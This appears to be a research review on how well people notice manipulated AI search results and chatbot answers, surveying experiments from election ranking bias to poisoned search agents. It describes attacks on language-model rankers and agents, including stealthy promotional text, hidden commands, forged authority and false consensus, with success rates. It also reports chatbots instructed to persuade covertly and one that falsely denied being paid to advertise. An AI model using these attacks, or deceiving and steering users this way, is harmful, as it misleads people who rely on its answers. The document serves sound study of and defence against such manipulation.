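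People who opened more web pages were no more accurate, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers chose questions on which online sources disagreed, and they took each of the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so someone who searched for confirmation of a wrong answer would often find it. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources. Yazan and colleagues suspect that these participants, having seen the chatbot's answer first, accepted the first page that matched it.

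These people checked, but many still misjudged what they found. A manipulator could create the same situation by planting a false claim on several websites. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way of checking answers. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. People who consult other AI tools may just be better at answering such questions.

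People who knew technical AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", were no more likely than others to check the chatbot's answers. But they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they read.

The share of people who always checked is probably higher in this study than in everyday life. All the participants knew the extension was recording their browsing, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they would have to install it. A large button marked "Web Search" also reminded participants that they could check.

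### AI answers compared with ordinary search

Several experiments suggest that people check less with an AI assistant than with a list of results, perhaps because a written answer makes checking feel unnecessary. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to research consumer products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI group made fewer queries and was more satisfied. The two groups made similarly accurate decisions when the AI's information was reliable. But on a difficult task where the AI often erred, its users tended to accept the first answer and did worse than the search engine group.

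Accepting an AI's first answer resembles clicking the first search result, but a results page also shows nine alternatives that the searcher can compare at a glance. A written answer usually presents a single conclusion, so the user has to ask to see another view.

Yazan and colleagues describe a similar result for medical questions, where people with access to AI checked other sources less and were less accurate than people without it. In another experiment, people verified claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they did worse when the explanation was wrong.

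Visiting fewer websites does not always do harm. Yazan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people chose the best of several options. Those with ChatGPT visited fewer external sites than those with Google and chose just as well. In another comparison, people felt more successful with Bing's chatbot than with its ordinary search, although their performance was no different. That feeling may be a problem if it makes people stop looking sooner.

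### How often do people open the sources?

AI summaries now appear above many search results, so it matters whether people look at the sources. Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024. A summary appeared for 49% of the queries phrased as questions and 51% of the health queries.

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Pew did not assign people to see summaries, and Google shows them mostly for particular kinds of query, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference.

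Yazan and colleagues similarly found that participants rarely opened the links a chatbot gave them, even though their task rewarded accuracy. These links made up about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. Based on the paper's averages, that is roughly 20 pages out of 2,000, or one for every 60 answers.

The other 1,980 or so pages are a reason not to read too much into low click rates. Most of these people checked by searching for themselves instead of following the chatbot's references, so counting only clicks on the links would have suggested that almost nobody checked anything. An independent search may even be the better test, because a manipulated answer is likely to cite the page used to manipulate it. But people can find out whether a reference supports the claim beside it only by opening that reference.

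## Which manipulations could a user notice at all?

Opening a source or searching elsewhere can expose a manipulation only if it has left evidence that the user can find. Some manipulations put odd words on the results page. Others can't be detected by reading the results carefully, because the evidence is only in the sources or in records that only the operator can see.

| Manipulation | What a careful reader could see on the results page | What opening or comparing sources could add | What only access to the system would show |
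|---|---|---|---|
| Odd words in a visible snippet | Repetition, or words that don't fit | Whether the rest of the page reads the same way | How far the words raised the page's score |
| Natural-sounding promotional text | At most, a favourable tone | Whether anyone independent agrees; the same phrases on unrelated pages | The page's score without the added text |
| Content that the machine reads and the visitor does not see | Usually nothing | That the visible page lacks the claim | The text the system took from the page |
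| Forged authority, or sources that falsely appear independent | Apparently strong support | An institution that nobody else mentions; citations that lead back to one page | Which sources shaped the answer, and when the system first found them |
| Changes made by the operator | Usually nothing | Different results on rival systems | The ranking rules and who changed them |

Attackers can combine these methods, for instance by giving a forged institution a well-written page.

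### Removing the odd words

The Glasgow participants had two clues: a snippet was oddly worded, and a comedian appeared among painkillers. Newer attacks can remove both clues by adding natural-sounding text to a page that already belongs in the list, such as a page for one coffee machine in a list of coffee machines.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, used a method that looks for text with three properties. It should make a language model rank a product higher, read like ordinary prose, and avoid the promotional phrases that a filter might look for. They measured how natural the text was by its perplexity, which indicates how surprising a language model finds it:

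$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words (or pieces of words), and $p$ is the probability the model gave each one, given the ones before it. If the model gave every word a 1 in 20 chance, the perplexity would be 20. StealthRank's texts had perplexities between about 50 and 110. Those from an older method that often produced gibberish were between about 1,700 and 196,000. Another method produced more fluent text than StealthRank, but at least half of its texts contained overtly promotional wording.

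A low score doesn't guarantee that people will find a text natural. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a similar attack called Rank Anything First and showed people pairs of texts, one from their method and one from StealthRank. People thought StealthRank's text looked more artificial or adversarial in 76.5% of the comparisons, and chose the Rank Anything First text in only 5.6%. The study didn't compare either one with an unaltered product description, so it doesn't show how often a shopper would notice the Rank Anything First text on its own.

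The attacks are also less powerful than they first appeared. Tang and colleagues reported that StealthRank moved products to an average position between 1.5 and 2.5 in lists of eight or ten. When Xing and colleagues tested StealthRank on lists of ten, the average position over four models and three types of product was about 5.7, no better than the 5.5 expected without an attack. Their own method averaged about 3.7. Xing and colleagues say earlier tests always put the promoted product last in the model's input, but Tang and colleagues describe shuffling the order, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

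All four of those models were small, and anyone can download them. Rank Anything First averaged 5.76 on GPT-5.1, a much larger commercial model, so it had no apparent benefit there. Xing and colleagues call reliable attacks on such models an open problem.

Manipulated text that reads naturally can also be less effective. Some of the texts from Rank Anything First were such ordinary continuations of the product description that they did not affect the ranking. Others used nearly the same generic phrases for different products. A shopper reading one listing would not notice this repetition, but a shop could find it by comparing all its listings.

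Software can pick up other traces that a reader would probably miss. *SCI-Defense* (2026) tested two filters on 1,776 of StealthRank's texts. A filter that looked for persuasive writing caught none of them, because they contained no persuasion. A perplexity filter caught 22% and wrongly flagged 0.23% of honest descriptions. Its threshold came from other data, and one fitted to these texts would have caught more.

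Perplexity can also be a misleading sign of manipulation. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) added short promotional texts to search snippets from public sites such as Reddit. The altered snippets had lower perplexity on average than the untouched ones, because people's posts are often less polished than a language model's writing. A filter that removed high-perplexity text would have discarded more of the genuine snippets than of the altered ones, and a reader who distrusts clumsy writing could make the same mistake.

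### False evidence works better than hidden text

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of manipulation in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using a test called SearchGEO. The test measures how often an AI search agent, a language model that runs searches and writes an answer from the results, recommends something an attacker has invented.

The researchers wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean search results and six times with manipulated ones. That made 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service. The false pages existed only inside the test, not on the web.

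| Manipulation | What the agent received | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | Instructions in parts of a page that visitors don't see | 0.3% |
| Hidden claims | False evidence in the same places | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A claim in the snippet that the page itself did not contain | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page posing as an expert source | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Three apparently independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
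| Chained false authority | A false authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Chen and colleagues argue that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse hidden commands. False evidence contains no command and leaves the model to reach the attacker's conclusion itself. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden commands worked 2.3% of the time, while hidden claims in the same places worked 18.2% of the time.

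Hidden text, the hardest of these manipulations for a visitor to see, rarely worked. The most successful attacks depended on pages that a user could open and read. But the user would find several sources making the same claim, and many people treat agreement between sources as a reason to believe an answer. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, false consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source or moving the false pages up or down the list made little difference.

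A user would have to check whether the sources were independent to find the deception. This is easier with chained authority because the citations lead back to a single page. The sources in a false consensus don't mention one another, so the user would need other evidence, such as who published them and when.

All these rates come from tests in which the first search for each question always returned the false pages, usually at the top. An attacker on the real web would first have to get those pages into the search results, so fewer attacks would succeed.

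#### Differences between models

The attack's overall success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet often flagged the false pages as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the others. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, recommended the attacker's product in 12.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues warn that people on cheaper plans may get weaker protection without knowing it, because the answers don't show how easily the model can be manipulated.

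A model that resists manipulation in one test can still fail another. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's choice in only 0.8% of the main cases, but when asked about add-ons for AI agents, it recommended invented ones in 17 of 18 cases. Claude Sonnet recommended none of the invented add-ons, but in a related test with clean search results, it wrongly rejected a real agent platform or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

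The published results cover models available by May 2026, so the percentages may already be out of date. Newer models were not always safer in these results. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better overall than Gemini 3 Flash, at 25.8%, but chained authority fooled it in 75% of cases, compared with 66% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.5, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the add-ons, accepted 16 of the 18 inventions.

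### Traces in the written answer

Many users read only the answer, so it matters whether the answer itself looks suspicious. Chen and colleagues gave an automated auditor each question and answer, but no information about whether an attack had taken place. It rated the answer's credibility from 0 to 1, based on factors such as factual basis, tone and internal consistency. Answers that recommended the attacker's product averaged 0.39, while answers given when the attack failed averaged 0.79. Chained authority was the most successful attack, but it also produced the least credible answers, averaging 0.32 when it worked.

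The auditor was a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, so these scores do not show what people would notice. It was also one of the models that best resisted the main attacks. It may have given answers lower scores partly because the recommended product was unfamiliar. People asking for a recommendation usually expect unfamiliar names.

Asking the same assistant to check its own work would probably help less. On the consumer technology questions, the auditor gave successfully manipulated answers an average score of 0.30, while the models that wrote them gave an average of 0.61.

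Even when chained authority did not win a recommendation, the answer still moved substantially towards the attacker's goal in 15% of cases, compared with the same model's answer to clean results. Such an answer might describe a type of product more favourably without naming the attacker's brand, so the reader would have no unfamiliar name to look up.

Zhang and colleagues were more pessimistic about long reports. They tested three open-source systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. The researchers added about 13 words to the snippet that the systems received from a single public page. When a system retrieved the altered snippet, its report mentioned the promoted item in 38 to 51% of cases. Across all runs, including those in which the snippet never appeared, the range was 22 to 37%.

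They describe the altered reports as stylistically indistinguishable from clean ones. Their evidence is that an altered report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to one another. But the clean reports being compared answered different questions, which would make them less similar anyway. A fairer test would compare two clean reports on the same question.

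Their conclusion is still plausible, because one false item changes little in a long report. One system, for example, recommended an invented Mexican restaurant alongside real ones in Austin, Texas, and cited a Reddit page. Readers could have discovered this by looking the restaurant up, but nothing in the report gave them a particular reason to check that one. In SearchGEO, the false recommendation was usually the main point of the answer, which may be why the auditor found more to object to.

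### Documented cases in live AI search

Most of these experiments kept their false content off the web, but Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested real services in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They made up a concept, published articles about it in April 2026 on sites that AI search tools often cite, and asked ten tools about it every day. Eight of the tools, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity, cited the articles within a week.

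An invented concept is an easy case because no honest pages compete with the false ones. Once a tool had started citing the articles about the concept, it cited them in 63% of its answers on average. For an opinion topic that others had already written about, the figure was 19%. Tools often cited an article without repeating its distinctive claims. Across these two topics and an invented product, 17.5% of all the answers collected that week cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated a distinctive claim.

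The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a made-up scientific technique. Within 28 minutes, the firm delivered 13 posts on five Chinese websites. An hour later, the AI search tool Doubao cited one of the posts and used the invented terms in its answer. The test covered one purchase and one tool, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

A user who asked Doubao about the technique would have seen an answer with a link to an article on Sohu, a large Chinese website. The article would have seemed to confirm the answer. A user who checked the accounts behind the posts could have found that those accounts had previously written about unrelated businesses. Liu and colleagues also suggest looking for near-identical posts and for posts published close together, but ordinary marketing can produce the same patterns. A user could not have seen any evidence of the payment.

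Sometimes users may have no source left to open. After 11 days, the researchers deleted the articles from their first experiment, but several tools continued to cite them. Doubao was still citing them four days later, when the test ended.

There are also signs that people are trying this for profit. Zhang and colleagues report that, after an early version of their paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said people were already posting content meant to influence AI answers. The communities changed their moderation in response. This does not establish how many of the attempts worked.

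Live systems can resist some false claims. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda often has published rebuttals, but an invented product or technique would not.

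### When the operator changes the ranking

A company that runs a search system can favour certain pages without altering any of them. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put the same set of questions to ten AI search tools and counted the sites each one cited. Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to sites belonging to or closely tied to its owner, ByteDance, which was 13.5 times those sites' share in the other tools' citations. Wenxin, which belongs to Baidu, gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, or 13.7 times their share in the other tools' citations.

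A company may have better access to its own sites or cover them more thoroughly, so these figures do not prove that either company intended to favour itself. Either way, a person reading one answer would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because each cited page could be relevant and accurate. Liu and colleagues could measure it only by comparing thousands of citations across rival tools.

Users may find a changed order just as hard to detect, since none of the Cornell students suspected that the researchers had rearranged Google's results. They could have compared the results with another search engine's, but search engines rank pages differently even when nobody has manipulated them. If an operator removes a page, users can notice its absence only if they already know the page exists. To establish that the removal was deliberate, an investigator would need the operator's own records.

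## How often do users notice a manipulation?

Users who haven't been warned about manipulation seldom notice it. In the experiments that measured this, the share of unwarned people who noticed a manipulated ranking or answer ranged from none to about half, with most figures below 20%. The Glasgow workshops gave no rate. The figures are hard to compare because researchers have tested for noticing in different ways and have rarely checked how often people suspect an unmanipulated system. Most of the experiments also can't show whether trust made people miss manipulations, because they gave everyone the same reasons to trust the system.

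### Biased rankings and undecided voters

Much of this research goes back to *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015; reproduced in full in Epstein, 2023), which tested whether the order of search results could change votes. In the first three experiments, people in one American city used a mock search engine to read about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rival candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate.

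Of the people shown biased results, 25% noticed the bias. The researchers then disguised it by swapping one result, so that a page favouring the other candidate ranked fourth. This time 15% noticed, a drop small enough to be chance. When that page ranked third, nobody noticed. In an online repeat of this last version with 2,100 Americans, 8.6% noticed. Among 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, ten people (0.5%) noticed.

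Epstein and Robertson counted people as aware only if they ticked a box saying that something about the rankings had bothered them and then wrote a comment suggesting bias. They did not ask about bias directly because that might suggest the answer, and they admit they probably missed some people who noticed. A person could see that the first page leaned towards Gillard without being bothered by it, perhaps because they assumed she was the more popular candidate. A person could also see that the results were one-sided without realising that someone had tampered with them.

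Other subjects produced higher rates. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) describe three experiments from 2016 with 1,137 Americans in which the bias was not disguised. The share who noticed it was 38.2% for artificial intelligence, 50.3% for fracking, and 28.6% for whether people are born gay. Participants said they knew the arguments about sexual orientation best, yet that subject had the lowest rate, so familiarity did not obviously help. These rates cover only people who saw biased results. Some people who saw balanced results might also have complained of bias, especially on a subject like fracking.

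In a later experiment, people saw similarly biased content on a search engine and two other platforms. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, only 20 of those who saw biased content (5.48%) showed any awareness of the bias.

#### How large was the effect?

Epstein and Robertson measured the effect on votes by what they called vote manipulation power:

$$\text{VMP}=\frac{x'-x}{x}$$

Here $x$ is the number of people who, before searching, preferred the candidate their results would favour, and $x'$ is the number who preferred that candidate afterwards. In the American online experiment, $x$ was 701 and $x'$ was 961, an increase of 37.1%. In India, where people already knew the candidates well, the increase was 10.6%.

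Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds together shifts towards opposing candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. With three candidates, it can exceed 100%. The 37.1% is the growth in the number of supporters, but Epstein and Robertson later treat it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Among everyone who saw biased results, the net movement was 260 people out of 1,400, or 18.6%. For the Indian experiment, Zweig puts the shift at 2% to 4% of voters, depending on the candidate. Epstein and Robertson also report 19.8% for India, a figure that leaves out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate.

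Even so, the effect on people who didn't know the candidates was substantial. In the American online experiment, Gillard finished with 70% of the vote among people whose results favoured her, 54% in the control group, and 33% among people whose results favoured Abbott.

Other experiments have found similar shifts. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, though Epstein wrote or co-wrote eight of them. In one of those eight, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, vote manipulation power was 44.1% with ordinary biased results and 48.7% with a biased answer box above them. That difference could be due to chance, but people who saw the box opened 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't.

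#### Noticing did not protect people

People who noticed the bias still moved towards the favoured candidate. In the American online experiment, vote manipulation power was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may even have strengthened the effect, because people trust search engines so much that a visible preference looks like a recommendation. The evidence for that is thin. With only 120 people, the true figure for those who noticed could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 58%. People also decided for themselves what they noticed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they read. (Alerts that warn people about biased rankings are a separate question.)

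The result is still useful because it means that a detection rate doesn't measure how many people a manipulation influenced. Someone who notices that a ranking leans one way can't easily work out what they would have thought after reading a balanced one.

### Advertisements inside answers

A manipulator has more ways to influence users through a written answer than through the order of a list. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues asked 179 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some got ordinary answers. Others got answers with products worked into the text, either with no label or with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

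Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people shown advertisements noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it.

When the chatbot used the more capable of two language models, people rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements as more credible than answers without any. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which fits Li and Aral's finding that people give credit for references they haven't opened. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it answered no.

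Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured on a larger scale how often users noticed a manipulation and how much it influenced them. They invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, and others used one instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book.

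Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed them first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
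| Placed them first in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The low scores for placement are less worrying than they look. Placement in search hardly changed what people chose, so they had little influence to detect, and a sponsored book at the top of a list looks like any other book at the top of a list. (The weak effect is a contrast with Google's results at Cornell, perhaps because readers choosing a novel go by their own taste.)

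Active persuasion, by contrast, changed many people's choices and left traces in the conversation, yet only 22.3% of participants exposed to it reported any bias. The main obstacle was becoming suspicious at all. People who did could usually tell what the chatbot was promoting, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

The chatbot's methods help explain why so few participants noticed the manipulation. It wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and it tended to attach caveats to the alternatives or describe them flatly. Those two tactics were most strongly associated with success, although Salvi and colleagues did not vary them separately. The chatbot rarely made things up, so a participant who checked each statement would have found few false ones. The bias lay mostly in the differences between the descriptions.

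#### What counts as noticing?

The labelled version raises a problem with these measurements. The system warned those participants that it would promote some books and labelled them "Sponsored", yet the average score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot argued. Some people may also have thought that openly labelled advertising did not count as bias, in which case the survey question produced part of the low score.

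*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids some of this confusion by separately measuring whether people flag a suspicious message during the conversation, whether they make the choice it steers them towards, and how much manipulation they later think there was. Someone could easily make that choice without flagging the message, as most of the book buyers did.

How much the persuasion harmed people choosing books is also debatable, because a sponsored novel, unlike a false answer to a factual question, may be as good as any other. When participants could swap their book for $1, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups exposed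 to persuasion and by about one point in the search group.

### False answers after two good rounds

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles the manipulation of a trusted ranker, because an AI assistant worked well for a while and then deceived some of its users. The 917 participants answered questions about short news videos in three rounds, on the Louvre robbery of 2025, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. A second also had an AI assistant that had processed the videos and was helpful throughout. For a third group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds but gave plausible, false answers in the third.

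The videos were always available, and each lasted less than five minutes. The researchers recorded whether each person had watched the part that contained the answer, so they could distinguish people who hadn't watched it from those who had and still answered incorrectly.

Among participants who had not watched the relevant part, accuracy in the deceptive round fell to about 20%. For the longer videos, such participants scored about 50% with no assistant and 85% with a helpful one. The 20% figure doesn't measure how many people noticed the deception, because the assistant failed to produce a false answer in up to 10% of cases and some people would have known or guessed the answer anyway.

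Participants who had watched did far better than those who had not, with accuracy only 5 to 9 points below that of people who had no assistant. Participants chose whether to watch, so the watchers may have been more careful in general. Still, most of those who made mistakes had not looked at the evidence, which was one click away.

Møller and colleagues did not ask participants to report manipulation, so their experiment did not measure how often people noticed it. The closest measure is how often participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part of the video, which they did for 8 to 10% of answers with the helpful assistant and 14 to 16% with the deceptive one. Some participants evidently found a false answer odd enough to check.

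Participants were about as confident with a deceptive assistant as with a helpful one or none at all, rating their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 on average in each case. This is hardly surprising, although Møller and colleagues call it alarming. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, and a plausible false answer gave them no more reason for doubt than a true one.

#### Was it earned trust?

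Between the first round and the third, the share of answers for which people asked the assistant without watching the relevant part of the video rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for long ones. A natural interpretation is that two helpful rounds had taught people to rely on the assistant. Møller and colleagues describe their results as an interaction between trust from the helpful rounds and the later deception.

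Everyone the assistant deceived had already had two good rounds, so the experiment can't show how much those rounds contributed to their acceptance of false answers. People might have accepted just as many in the first round, out of general confidence in AI or a wish to finish quickly. Their growing use of the assistant could also come from practice with the interface or boredom with the videos. A fourth group given false answers in round one would have helped to show how much the good rounds mattered.

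### When the advisor's record varies

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied a chatbot's track record. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot, with the fifth conversation serving as the test. In the first four, the chatbot argued always for the right answer, always for the wrong answer or, in some of the experiments, for each half the time. Participants were told that it might not always be correct.

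In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% adopted the chatbot's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants never learned the right answers, and the chatbot persuaded 90% of them if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong.

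People had very little confidence in their own answers to these questions. The third experiment, with 420 participants, was a harder test. For each person's last question, the researchers chose the one that person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some people had a conversation with the advisor, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave its answer without reasons. The table gives the share who abandoned their correct answer.

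| What participants received | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback on earlier answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The differences in the rows without feedback are small enough to be chance. A record affected people only if they could see it.

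Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors. Their first two experiments support this, but the third suggests that people can also gain trust. In that experiment, one advisor argued for the truth in four conversations and later for a falsehood. It talked 67% of people out of a correct answer when feedback had shown them its perfect record, but only 38% when they had received no feedback. This is some of the best evidence that visible competence makes people more likely to accept a later falsehood.

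But self-doubt could explain part of that difference. Each participant had confidently got two of the first four questions wrong, so the feedback showed them their own mistakes as well as the advisor's success. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the experiment could show whether people accepted advice but not whether trust made them check less.

The results make it less certain that two good rounds mattered much in the video experiment, where participants received no feedback. They could have checked the assistant against the videos, but most didn't. Beck and colleagues' participants also received no feedback, and a good start made no difference to them. But in Glasgow, people could see for themselves that a list of famous doctors was good.

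Participants were poor at explaining the errors they did recognise. When feedback had shown that the chatbot was wrong every time, they rated the likelihood that it was making mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, almost as high as the 5.9 they gave the true explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them.

### Suspicion and discernment

A detection rate alone can mislead. Someone who calls every output manipulated has a detection rate of 100%, even if they can't tell manipulated outputs from untouched ones. To measure that ability, researchers also need the false alarm rate, the share of untouched outputs that people wrongly call manipulated.

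*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports both how often users recognised a manipulation and how often they raised a false alarm. Participants made decisions in a made-up setting where the researchers knew the right answers, with advice from a language model that drew on documents it retrieved. In the manipulated version, attackers had corrupted some of the sources and the model had instructions to reframe the evidence, which reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. After a disclosure about the manipulation, 60% of the people with the manipulated system recognised it. The false alarm rate was 30%.

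Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It supposes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. Manipulated outputs arouse more on average, but the two curves overlap. A person calls an output manipulated when their suspicion passes some threshold. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity:

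$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With Choi and colleagues' figures,

$$d'=z(0.60)-z(0.30)=0.25-(-0.52)\approx 0.8$$

A sensitivity of 0 means people are guessing. At 0.8, people who saw equal numbers of manipulated and clean outputs would classify about 65% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

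Sensitivity measures discernment, while the threshold reflects how suspicious a person is. The two can change independently. These three groups would have the same sensitivity:

| Group | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to suspect | 78% | 50% |
| As in *The Illusion of Choice* | 60% | 30% |
| Slow to suspect | 31% | 10% |

The first group's detection rate is more than twice the last group's only because the first group is more willing to say that something is wrong.

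Trust could reduce detection in two ways. If people still read the results but need stronger grounds before they object, their threshold has risen, and they should object less often to both manipulated and sound results. If they stop reading, they lose the information that separates good results from bad, and their sensitivity falls. Yazan and colleagues' results look more like a higher threshold, since people who trusted chatbots agreed with them more often whether the answer was right or wrong. Encouraging people to speak up might be enough if their threshold has risen, but it wouldn't help those who have stopped reading, because they wouldn't have noticed a problem.

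In the commercial experiment, 22.3% of people who met active persuasion reported bias. How well they detected it depends on the false alarm rate, the share who would have reported bias in an honest chatbot. That rate is unknown because every version of the system promoted sponsored books. If it was about 6%, these participants were as discerning as Choi and colleagues' but less willing to report bias. If it was 22%, they could not tell the difference at all. The closest substitute for an honest version is the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, where the published scores imply that roughly 10% reported bias. On that basis, sensitivity to the persuasion was about 0.5.

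#### What the disclosure changes

The 60% who recognised the manipulation and the 30% who suspected a clean system had all heard about manipulation before they gave their verdict. Such a disclosure makes manipulation seem more likely, so people need less evidence to suspect it, which raises both detection and false alarms. Without it, fewer than 60% would presumably have recognised the manipulation, and some of the 30% would probably never have thought of it.

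If a warning only lowered people's threshold, their sensitivity would stay at 0.8. But people who know that something may be wrong can also recheck the evidence for it, as the Glasgow participants did after prompting, and this would raise their sensitivity. The estimate of 0.8 is therefore probably too high for people who have had no warning. The wording of the disclosure also matters, because if it tells people outright that someone has manipulated the system in front of them, their answers partly measure whether they believe the researchers.

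Disclosure can also change people's general opinion of a system. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out an AI agent's manipulative tactics. People who used it changed their beliefs less and rated the agent's advice as more biased than people who did not. Even after the researchers told everyone the agent's real motive, those who had used the interface rated the advice lower than the others did. So people who end up with the same facts about an agent may still judge it differently, depending on whether they learned of the manipulation during the conversation or afterwards.

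Handing decisions to AI agents would not remove the problem. Choi and colleagues also tested such agents and found that manipulation reduced their accuracy by up to 28 points, a smaller drop than people's. The agents corrected an initial decision in light of new evidence 93% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But they wrongly suspected manipulation 48% of the time, so they would have to catch about 77% of real manipulations to match people's sensitivity.

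### The experiments compared

The table gives "none" where the researchers report no false alarm rate for people.

| Study | Manipulation | Were users warned? | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Was trust varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Robertson, three small experiments | Search results in an order that favoured one candidate | No | 25% undisguised, 15% and 0% disguised | None | No |
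| Epstein and Robertson, large experiments | The same | No | 8.6% in the US, 0.5% in India | None | No |
| Epstein and Li | Search results in an order that favoured one opinion | No | 28.6% to 50.3% | None | No |
| Tang, Sun and colleagues | Advertisements in a chatbot's answers | Some had a "Sponsored" link | About half noticed the link | None | No |
| Salvi and colleagues, placement | Sponsored books listed first | No | 2.9% in search, 3.6% in chat | None | No |
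| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | Chatbot argued for sponsored books | No | 17.9%, or 9.5% when it hid its intent | None | No |
| Salvi and colleagues, labelled persuasion | The same, with labels | Yes | 35.1% | None | No |
| Møller and colleagues | False answers in the third round | No | Not measured; 14% to 16% of answers checked against the video | None | No, everyone had two good rounds first |
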